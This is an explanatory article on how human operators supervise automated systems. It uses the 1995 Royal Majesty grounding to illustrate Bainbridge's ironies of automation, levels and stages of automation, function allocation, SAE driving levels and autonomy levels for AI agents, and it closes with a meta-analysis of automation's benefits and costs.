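# How human operators and autonomous machines share control: models from cognitive psychology

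## The basic ideas of supervising machines

Human–automation interaction is a field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines that do part of a task for them. Automation means a machine doing work that a person did or could do. The operator is the person who stays responsible for the task, such as a pilot using autopilot, a controller in a chemical plant, a doctor reading a computer's diagnosis, or a programmer who has given a job to a software agent. Operators have to decide what to leave to the machine, how closely to watch it, when to believe it and when to take over. Psychologists have modeled each of these decisions.

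The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a useful illustration of the models, because the ship's navigation system had worked well for years and neither bad weather nor tired officers contributed.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes out, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and compass heading alone. This method did not account for sideways drift, and wind and sea were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. At 22:25 the next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought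 they were. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, explained in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) how the error went undetected for some 33 hours. The receiver did signal the change, with a one-second chirp like a wristwatch alarm and the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, away from the main console. It also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that flag. The officers relied on a different alarm, which would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions were essentially identical and the alarm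 did not sound.

The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it by hand on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart matched the console even when the GPS was wrong. A second receiver, which used land-based Loran-C radio signals, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which seems too small a gap for an error that had been growing for more than a day. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

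As the ship neared the coast, the crew had better evidence of its position. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west, but glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer, on the next watch, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer acknowledged the reports without changing course.

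The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first in its statement of probable cause, along with poor training by the cruise line, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retold the voyage from the crew's side and objected to the emphasis on what the officers failed to do. They start from local rationality, the idea that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited attention. They distinguish data that were available from data that an officer could in practice observe. The letters DR were available for the whole voyage, but they were about one-sixth the size of the position figures beside them, so an officer checking the screen for a position could read it without noticing them.

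Lützhöft and Dekker's reading explains better why three watch officers and the master all missed the same thing, which would be an odd coincidence if each had just been careless. Their reading of the false buoy report is less convincing. They suggest that to the second officer "passed the buoy" may have meant only "passed the place where the buoy should be". That is possible, but the master's standing orders required the officer to report not seeing a buoy, and the master was asking in order to get a check that did not come from the machine.

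### Supervisory control and the limits of the supervisor

The officers' job that night was supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, watching it work and intervening when needed, instead of controlling the process by hand. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, used a diagram to show how its structure differs from that of manual control. Manual control has a single loop, in which the operator reads a display, moves a control and sees the process respond. Supervisory control puts a computer between the operator and the process, which creates two loops. In the inner loop, the computer continually measures and adjusts the process. In the outer loop, the operator gives the computer instructions and receives reports from it.

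Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the supervisor six jobs: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring its work, noticing that it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. These jobs draw on quite different mental abilities. In *Automation*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan compares modelling the operator to modelling "management" and expects no single model to cover it. On the *Royal Majesty*, the inner loop worked correctly on a wrong input, and the outer loop passed the same input to the officers, so the ship appeared to them to be on course.

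Cognitive psychology treats the person in the outer loop as a processor of information with limited capacity. Attention is limited, so looking at one display means neglecting another. Working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, is also small, so people group details into coarser units called chunks. For example, a watch officer can remember that the ship is "in the lane, on track" instead of remembering its latitude and longitude. Workload is the demand a task makes on this limited capacity.

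A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. In supervisory control, the model has to cover the process, the outside forces acting on it and the goals. Operators need a mental model because nobody can learn to run a ship or a reactor purely by trial and error. With a good model, they can try an action in their heads before taking it.

Sheridan measures separately how definite an operator's model is and how true it is. Suppose there are 16 possible states, which for a navigator might be squares of sea. If all are equally likely, his uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If he becomes certain of one square, he has no uncertainty left and 4 bits of knowledge. If he instead gives a probability of ½ to one square and ¼ to each of two others, he has 1.5 bits of uncertainty and 2.5 bits of knowledge. This measure doesn't depend on whether he is right. To measure truth, Sheridan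 compares the operator's probabilities p with reference probabilities q, which may be the truth, for example by the relative entropy Σ q log(q/p). The sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. It becomes infinite if the operator gives probability zero to something that is true. Sheridan notes that in practice a person who starts at zero and updates by Bayes's rule will stay at zero, however much evidence arrives.

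No real officer is at exactly zero, but the second officer was close enough to treat a missing buoy as a radar fault and strange lights as unimportant. Sheridan also cites Rouse's finding that people searching for a fault look for evidence that confirms their hypothesis and neglect evidence against it. The chief officer's handling of the radar target fits this finding well.

### Bainbridge's ironies

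In *Ironies of Automation*, published a dozen years before the grounding, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that the usual way of designing automation leads to this kind of trouble. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect.

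She begins with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to remove him from the system. But designers also make errors, and these become a major source of operating problems. The operator is also still left with whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks were not chosen to suit a person or to fit together, so the operator may get little support in doing them. They amount to monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

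Takeover is the harder of the two. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process also depends on practice, because people easily retrieve what they use often and build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack that experience.

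Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator lacks a current picture of the process when he suddenly has to take over. A person who controls a process by hand keeps such a picture in mind, made up more of predictions, decisions and planned actions than of raw readings. Bainbridge calls this working storage, and it takes time to build. She reports that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the plant. An operator who must take over in a hurry cannot do this, so he acts on minimal information. Something has probably gone wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling, so he should be more skilled and less loaded than average, but he is likely to be neither.

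That leaves monitoring, which is harder than it looks. People cannot monitor a display effectively for long when almost nothing happens on it, so designers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers may require operators to keep a log so that they stay attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The hourly position fixes on the Royal Majesty were a log of this sort.

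Bainbridge's deepest objection is that even a perfectly attentive operator could not monitor the computer adequately. The company installed it because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why his judgement should be trusted if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Good automation also makes a developing fault harder to notice, because it compensates for the fault and hides the trend until it is too late to control. Bainbridge therefore insists that "automatic systems should fail obviously", unlike the receiver on the Royal Majesty.

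Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because the more successful the automation, the less the operator practises in ordinary work. The manufacturer of the Royal Majesty's bridge system offered classroom and simulator courses on it, but according to Lützhöft and Dekker the ship's owners did not buy them.

"Ironies of Automation" is a short paper that draws on other people's studies and on observation of industry, and it reports no new experiment. Bainbridge also limits the argument. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can shut itself down and nobody needs to take over. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, no operator could help, so the response must be automatic. Where alarms are frequent, the operator gets practice in normal work. The ironies apply most strongly to systems that rarely fail, cannot simply stop, and leave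 a person just enough time to respond that he can be held responsible. Her example is an aircraft in flight, and a ship approaching a shoal at 14 knots is a similar case.

### Why the remaining work changes

Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, express the common view that automation changes human activity in ways its designers often do not foresee. Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the opposing belief that a machine can take over a person's function and leave everything around it unchanged. For example, a designer who hands position-fixing to a GPS receiver and an autopilot may expect the rest of the work on a ship's bridge to go on as before.

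The Royal Majesty case shows some of the ways automation changes an operator's work. The officers had to keep track of what mode each device was in and what that meant for the others, a task no earlier navigator had. Their work now centred on the console instead of the chart table, which took them away from the one screen that showed the fault. The error also had no visible effect for more than a day, whereas a navigator who misreads a position by hand may find out at the next fix.

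People also adapt to a machine in ways that its designers did not plan. In earlier months the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump about and set off the position alarm. The crew called this chopping, and it taught them to expect a jumping map and an alarm whenever the GPS had trouble. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna, which largely fixed the problem. But the move left the cable in the open, where people could trip over it, and left the crew believing that a steady map was a correct one. The NTSB describes a related shift, in which operators come to treat a backup warning as their main source of information and stop looking at the primary indicator. The researchers Wiener and Curry had warned of this shift in 1980.

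Automation can lower people's workload, but whether it does depends on what they still have to do. Among the studies Bainbridge reviewed, Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the busy setting of a cockpit simulator. In another study, by Ephrath, computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's answers.

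The NTSB's findings give some support to the view that the Royal Majesty was simply badly engineered. A loud external alarm on the receiver, or an autopilot that compared GPS with Loran-C, might have prevented the accident. Both remedies were inexpensive and sensible, but each would have added another automatic device that someone must understand and not rely on too heavily. The position alarm had itself been such a safeguard. Better engineering would have prevented the ship from running aground in this way, but it would not have changed the officers' role.

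### Trust, reliance and situation awareness

Trust, reliance and situation awareness are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the machine will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine or following its output. Situation awareness is perceiving what matters in the situation, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

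How much operators rely on a machine can differ from how much they trust it. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often under heavy load. Nothing in the observation suggests that the computer had become less capable.

In ordinary operation the three affect one another in a loop, which starts with the allocation of tasks. Because the GPS fixed the ship's position, the officers saw that position mainly as a symbol on a map. For months they had seen a steady map and punctual arrivals, and this shaped their trust in the GPS. Their trust then shaped their monitoring, so the second officer treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to check whether the GPS was working. Their monitoring determined what they knew of the situation and whether they would intervene.

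The loop closes because operators learn about a machine's errors only by catching them or by suffering the consequences. An operator who seldom checks will seldom find a fault, and each uneventful voyage looks like further proof that the machine is reliable. A visible failure can correct this impression, as it once did when the crew saw chopping and remembered that the GPS could be wrong. In the June 1995 failure, the map stayed steady and nobody noticed an alarm. When the ship veered five minutes before it ran aground, the second officer first thought that something had gone wrong with the steering.

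## Dividing a task between person and machine

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a task go to the person and which to the machine. On the ship Royal Majesty, for example, a GPS receiver fixed the ship's position and the officers were supposed to check it. Designers usually decide how to divide a task long before any operator uses the system. Researchers in human factors, the discipline of fitting machines to the people who use them, have been looking for a good way to make this decision since 1951.

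### The Fitts list

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on air navigation that compared the abilities of people and machines. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints the comparison. According to the report, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once. A designer who uses the list assigns each function to whichever performs it better.

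Inagaki contrasts the Fitts list, which starts from human abilities, with two cruder strategies. In leftover allocation, engineers automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator, an arrangement Bainbridge criticized. In economic allocation, a person performs a function if employing them costs less than automating it. Neither strategy considers what people are like, and the operator may not be sure which functions are theirs.

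It is still hard to use. Critics in the 1980s and 1990s called it too general and pointed out that it contains no numbers. Sheridan later added that designers would need data on how well people and machines do each function in a given setting, and that such data mostly do not exist. An operator's advantage can also disappear during a shift as the operator tires or runs short of time. Inagaki concludes that designers must decide both who does a function and when. Pilots, for example, often fly the take-off by hand and leave the cruise to the autopilot.

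Sidney Dekker and David Woods mocked the abbreviation for "men are better at, machines are better at" in the title of *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). They rejected the assumption that people and machines have fixed strengths which a designer can simply combine. This assumption is a form of the substitution myth, because handing a function to a machine also gives the person new strengths and weaknesses. A navigator may be good at spotting an odd position when he works it out himself but bad at it when he copies it from a screen. The designer could not have found that weakness on a list of what people do well and badly, because giving the calculation to the machine created it.

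De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a scientific theory, arguing that it meets six criteria for judging theories, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. This helps explain why people still cite it, but a plausible theory can still leave out the changes that Dekker and Woods describe. Sheridan's answer is more useful to designers. Following Jordan (1963), he would stop treating person and machine as competitors, keep the facts about what each does well, and treat the two as complementary.

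The Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard (2003) contains two different approaches to deciding what to automate. Under one rule, designers should automate only the functions that machines perform well. Under another, they should work from the system's goals rather than from a comparison of automated and manual operation.

### Ten levels of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function entirely to either the person or the machine. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described the arrangements in between with a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time.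 At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

The steps between levels differ in size. If the operator is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. At level 7 the operator can no longer prevent the action, but may be able to undo it. From level 8 upwards, the operator may not know that it happened.

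Inagaki places the collision-avoidance system on airliners at level 4. It tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they are supposed to begin within five seconds. It does not move the controls, and the pilots may disregard it if they are certain it is wrong. A single level cannot describe some other equipment, such as the system on the Royal Majesty, which collected position data, drew a map and steered the ship. Shneiderman notes, in a paper discussed below, that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the published levels.

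### Four stages, with a level for each

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work before grading it. Their four stages roughly follow the way a person handles information:

- **Acquiring information.** Sensors gather data, and the machine may also highlight or filter them. Inagaki's example is an engine fire during take-off, when an airliner may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches, say, 400 feet.
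- **Analysing information.** The machine combines data or predicts what will happen, as when a control-room screen extends a graph of reactor readings into the future.
- **Selecting an action.** The machine proposes or chooses what to do, as the collision-avoidance system does.
- **Carrying out the action.** The machine does the work, as a photocopier does when it sorts and staples.

Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system is described by a set of levels rather than a single one. The ten levels fit the third stage best, but Inagaki extends them to diagnosis. A program that lists several possible causes is at level 2 or 3, and one that names only the most likely cause is at level 4.

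In the model's design procedure, the designer picks a provisional level for each stage and first asks how these levels would affect the operator. In a companion article, *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman lists four things to check: workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking the machine less than one should) and loss of skill. If the proposal does badly, the designer changes a level and checks again. The designer considers the secondary criteria only after this, including how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its wrong decisions would be. The order matters because a very reliable machine can still leave the operator unable to take over from it, as Bainbridge argued.

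### A worked example: the pain-relief pump

Suppose a hospital gives patients morphine through an infusion pump after surgery. Too much morphine slows breathing dangerously, so a nurse must watch for signs of overdose. The task has one function at each stage: alerting the nurse to symptoms, diagnosing their cause, recommending treatment and running the pump. Here are two ways to automate it.

| Stage | Profile A: the machine informs | Profile B: the machine acts |
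|---|---|---|
| Acquiring: alerting to symptoms | Sensors track breathing and blood oxygen and sound an alert | The same |
| Analysing: diagnosing | The computer lists likely causes, such as overdose, deep sleep or a loose sensor | The computer names one cause |
| Selecting: recommending treatment | The nurse decides | The computer picks a treatment, and the nurse has 30 seconds to veto it |
| Carrying out: running the pump | The pump holds the rate that the nurse set | The computer changes the rate itself |

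The designer first considers the nurse. Profile A keeps her in practice at diagnosis and makes her think about each patient, but on a busy night she may have more alerts than she can handle. Profile B lightens her load, but if she rarely needs to veto its recommendations, she may stop reading them, and after a year she may be slower to recognise an overdose herself. One remedy is to add profile A's list of causes to profile B, so she can see what else might explain the reading.

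The designer then considers reliability and the harm an error could do, which differs sharply between treatments. If the computer pauses the pump because a sensor has slipped, the patient is in pain until the nurse arrives. If it raises the dose on a false reading, the patient may die. A sensible design would therefore give this one stage two levels of automation, letting the computer pause the pump by itself and report that it has done so, but only suggest a higher dose.

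The FAA standard advises that a machine should only suggest actions when uncertainty and risk are high. Taken literally, this would also forbid the automatic pause. Inagaki gives a reason to doubt such a broad rule. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a warning of high ground but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft crashed. Nobody is likely to want full thrust and speed brakes together, and Inagaki thinks a system that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash.

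Dividing a task by the four stages can also split it in the wrong places. The FAA standard recommends automating a practised sequence of actions either as a whole or not at all, since automating part of it brings no benefit and may make performance worse. An experienced nurse may look at the patient's chest, judge the breathing and reach for the pump as one practised sequence. Automating only the step of judging the breathing may slow the nurse down.

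The procedure treats loss of skill as a drawback, but a student nurse has not yet acquired the skill. *The generative paradox* (2026) proposes "developmental function allocation", which counts the capability that an allocation builds or preserves as one of its results. The designer would use expert analysis of the task and the known mistakes of novices to identify in advance the acts that matter most for learning, and would consider which should stay with the learner. It is not yet clear how to measure that capability, but the proposal addresses Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators.

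### Allocation by expected value

For failure detection, a designer can calculate whether to assign the task to the person or the machine. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare the average result of each option. The designer needs to know the probability of a failure, how often the person and the machine each miss failures or raise false alarms, and the benefit of each right decision and the harm of each wrong one.

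If correct decisions cost nothing and bring no separate benefit, the expected cost of either choice is

p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

where p is the probability of a failure, m the chance of missing one when it occurs, f the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and M and F the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The side with the lower total gets the job.

In the pump example, with invented figures, the nurse misses 30% of dangerous slowdowns in breathing and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks when there is no danger. The machine misses only 5% but raises a false alarm in 10% of those checks. A miss counts as a loss of 1,000 units and a false alarm as a loss of 5. On a ward of very sick patients, where 1 check in 100 occurs during a dangerous slowdown, the nurse's expected loss is 0.01 × 0.30 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 5, or about 3.05 units per check. The machine's is about 1.0, so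 the machine should do the detecting.

On a ward where only 1 check in 1,000 finds real danger, the expected loss is about 0.35 for the nurse and 0.55 for the machine, so the nurse should do the check. The two losses are equal when roughly 1 check in 560 finds danger. The better choice differs between the wards even though the abilities of the nurse and the machine do not, and the Fitts list cannot express this. The result also depends on the loss assigned to a miss, and a hospital that set it at 10,000 units would choose the machine on both wards.

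The calculation's weak point is that it treats the error rates as fixed, an assumption Dekker and Woods attacked. On the healthier ward, only about 1 in 106 of the machine's alarms would be real. The FAA standard warns that people tend to ignore or switch off alarms that are usually false, so a nurse working with this machine might well miss more than 30%. Sheridan and Parasuraman say their method can also compare modes of automation, so the designer could enter "nurse with alarm" as a third candidate. But the designer would have to measure its error rates by watching nurses use the alarm, because they can't be calculated from the separate figures for nurse and machine. The formula also leaves out speed, so it counts a nurse who notices the danger four minutes too late as a success.

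### Do levels help designers?

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to this question. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the issue opened with a critique by David Kaber of North Carolina State University. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Kaber worried that experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results. He also thought that models built on human information processing might not describe what operators do in complex systems. He still wanted to keep and refine the levels, because they are convenient and designers have nothing better.

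Christopher Wickens, who co-developed the four-stage model, defended the scheme in a reply to Kaber in the same issue. The main evidence for his position is a 2014 meta-analysis in which he and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments. It supports a general prediction that more automation helps in routine work and hurts when the machine fails. That prediction can be useful even if designers cannot use it to choose between level 5 and level 6.

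Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to consider dropping the concept of levels of automation altogether. They noted that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students. They considered these four alongside their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. Across the five studies, more automation went with better routine performance in one, worse performance in another, and no clear difference in three. In the nuclear study, situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the usual prediction.

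Five studies are not many, and the comparison method scores a statistically insignificant result as zero, so a small experiment that missed a real effect counts as showing none. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about this method themselves. Their evidence shows that researchers had done little to test the general prediction on professionals doing their own jobs, but it does not refute the prediction. They accept that it may hold for simple work.

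Jamieson and Skraaning also describe people who tried to use levels of automation and gave up. Several airlines based their policies on a fixed scale of cockpit automation, then found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit a scale. The airlines rewrote the policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on designs for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether a crew should deal with many automated agents or with one that represents them all, and which crew member should talk to it, but they found no useful guidance in the research on levels.

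The airlines' complaint applies mainly to a single ladder, which the four-stage model was meant to avoid. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that if designers keep adding separate ladders for each stage and function, they will be describing every system individually and have no general predictions left. That seems right. Stages and levels help a designer state a proposed allocation precisely, as with the pump, but the designer still has to test that allocation with the people who will use it.

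### High automation with high human control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale from manual to automatic, because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that good designs can have a lot of both. In a phone camera, for instance, the software sets focus and exposure, while the user frames the picture, previews the result and can touch the screen to move the focus.

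Shneiderman's main medical example is also a pain-relief pump, though here the patient is in control. A plain drip that delivers a fixed amount has little automation and gives the patient little control. A pump that sets doses from sensor readings has more automation but still gives the patient little control, and sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control and has little automation beyond a lockout between doses, typically of 6 to 10 minutes. His preferred design keeps the trigger, uses software to choose a safe dose for that patient, explains the limits to the patient, and has a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

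This design combines high automation with high control, but it does so by dividing the function. The patient decides when to ask for relief, and the software determines how much to give. The trade-off remains for the size of a dose, because if the patient wants more than the software allows, only one of them can control the amount. The four-stage model already allows for such mixtures, so Shneiderman is unfair to read it as pointing towards full automation. His criticism applies better to the ten-level scale. He offers examples but no experiment, and he says the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy.

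He also grants that some tasks should be fully automated or left entirely to people. Airbags must deploy automatically because no one has time to intervene, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves.

### The driving levels

The best-known levels of automation today are those for cars, published by the standards body SAE International. Kaber cites their adoption as evidence that levels are useful, while Shneiderman cites them as a harmful example of one-dimensional thinking. The SAE levels are easier to understand as a classification of responsibility, though both Kaber and Shneiderman treat them as a scale of how much the machine does.

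In the 2016 edition, the driver at level 0 does all the driving. At level 1 the car continuously controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver must still watch the road. At level 3 the car also watches the road under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4 the driver no longer has to be ready to take over while those conditions hold, and at level 5 the car can drive wherever a human driver could.

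The important line is between levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch the road and notice the car's mistakes passes from the driver to the car. Little may change in the four stages, since a level 2 car already senses the lane and the traffic, interprets them, chooses a speed and steers. The trade-off that Shneiderman dislikes is appropriate for responsibility, because drivers, manufacturers and courts all need to know who was supposed to be watching.

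The levels do not show whether a person can do what they require. A level 2 driver may not have to steer or use the pedals but must still watch continuously, the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge said people do badly. A level 3 driver may look away but must resume driving when the system requests it. Neither task is clearly easier than driving at level 0, so a higher level does not mean an easier task.

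Jamieson and Skraaning object that the standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect the car's speed or steering. The omission makes sense if the aim is to identify who is driving, because a brief intervention does not change that. It makes less sense for a designer who wants to predict drivers' behavior, since a driver who expects the car to brake automatically may follow the car ahead more closely.

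### Grading software agents

Recent proposals for grading AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, resemble the driving levels more than the four stages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent asks. An approver is asked only about risky or specified steps, and an observer can watch and stop the agent but does not otherwise take part. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent could still be designed to ask often.

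The four stages can distinguish between agents that give the user the same role. Suppose two agents are repairing a software fault, and both need the user's approval before they install a fix. The first shows the user the error records, three possible causes and the reason for choosing one. The second searches the records itself, discards what looks irrelevant and presents a finished fix. In both cases the user is an approver, and the last stage is at level 5. But the second agent has automated the first two stages almost completely, so its user cannot easily tell whether it discarded evidence of the real cause.

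The four-stage model describes a single pass from information to action, but an agent may repeat those stages hundreds of times and set itself smaller goals along the way. None of the four stages clearly includes planning, which Sheridan counted among the supervisor's jobs. The roles in Feng and colleagues' scheme do cover planning, since a collaborator shares it and an approver mostly does not.

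Rating a whole agent on either scheme reveals little about how much harm a mistake would do. Another 2025 proposal, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, comes closer by rating autonomy separately from efficacy, meaning how far an agent can affect its surroundings. The pump example suggests going further and setting the level of autonomy separately for each action. A company might let an agent read files and edit a test copy without asking, but require approval before it deletes customer records.

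## What more automation gains and what it costs

After describing two versions of a machine by stage and level, a designer still has to predict how each will affect the operator. Wickens defended the general prediction that more automation helps in routine work, where it should also lighten workload, but hurts when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

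Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with a computer that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. With a more automated version, surgeons should be faster and more accurate and have less to think about. But if the computer makes an error, they should do worse than surgeons using a less automated version.

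The explanation is mostly about attention. When a machine does more of the job, the operator turns their attention to other things, which is often why people buy the machine. But the operator then knows less about the state of the process and has more catching up to do if the machine stops or goes wrong.

### Which system is more automated?

To test the prediction, researchers need a way to tell which of two systems is more automated. Degree of automation ranks systems by combining stage and level. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it has a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or both a later stage and a higher level. The pain-relief pump that names one cause and picks a treatment therefore has a higher degree of automation than the pump that lists causes and leaves the treatment to the nurse.

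Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by how automated they are. Suppose one pump makes the whole diagnosis and leaves treatment to the nurse, while another gives her little help with the diagnosis but suggests several treatments. The first has a higher level of automation, but the second's automation reaches a later stage, and nobody has a common scale for weighing level against stage.

Designers need to know at what point more automation makes failures more harmful, as well as whether it does. If the harm from a failure stays flat until automation is very high and then climbs, a designer can stop just before the climb and get most of the benefit without making failures worse. If the harm rises with every increase in automation, any added benefit comes with worse failures.

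### The evidence from 18 experiments

For their 2014 meta-analysis, Wickens and colleagues searched the literature from 1990 onwards and found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The rules could order the systems in all 18. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation, giving manual work a rank of 0, and then by how well people did. Conditions tied on performance unless the original researchers had found a statistically significant difference between them.

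They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if both rankings put every pair of conditions in the same order, −1 if the orders are always opposite, and around 0 if agreements and disagreements cancel out. Suppose an experiment has three versions of a machine, and people do significantly better with the most automated version than with the other two, which don't differ. Two of the three pairs agree with the ranking by automation, and the third is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about .82. They calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results.

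| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 better, 3 no different, 1 worse |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.34 | 5 worse, 4 not worse |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −.24 | 6 lower, 4 no different, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 lower, 4 no different, 2 higher |

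"Return to manual control" here means that the machine broke down completely and people had to do its task by hand. The benefit in routine work is the clearest result. The costs are in the predicted direction but less consistent. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Even so, the workload result narrowly missed significance and the situation awareness result barely reached it.

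Coding the results as ranks made it possible to combine experiments that had measured very different things, but it discarded the size of every effect. A trivial but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one, and each experiment has equal weight in the average, whatever its number of participants. A designer therefore can't use these figures to calculate expected value, because that requires knowing how much worse people do after a failure.

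Some experiments measured situation awareness by asking people directly what was going on, but the researchers also counted certain errors as lost awareness, such as following the machine's wrong advice. Lost awareness would then be expected to go with poor performance during failures, because the same mistakes can count as both.

The researchers concluded that no degree of automation brings benefits without drawbacks. This goes against an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, which suggested that medium levels are best. The researchers' method can't settle the question, because tau shows only whether performance tends to fall as automation rises. It would be negative both if performance declined steadily and if it stayed flat until dropping at the highest levels of automation.

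### Does it cost more when the machine chooses?

The most practical claim in the meta-analysis is that operators become much more vulnerable when the machine starts choosing actions for them. The researchers inferred this from six experiments that compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also selected actions. In these experiments, more automation was associated with better routine performance (average tau +.68) and worse performance when operators returned to manual control (average tau −.90).

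They attributed this to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember better what they have produced themselves. A nurse who chooses each treatment has to think about the patient's condition, so she has it fresh in mind when the computer fails, while a nurse who only approves treatments may not. The researchers advised designers to keep operators involved in decisions wherever a return to manual control would be a serious matter.

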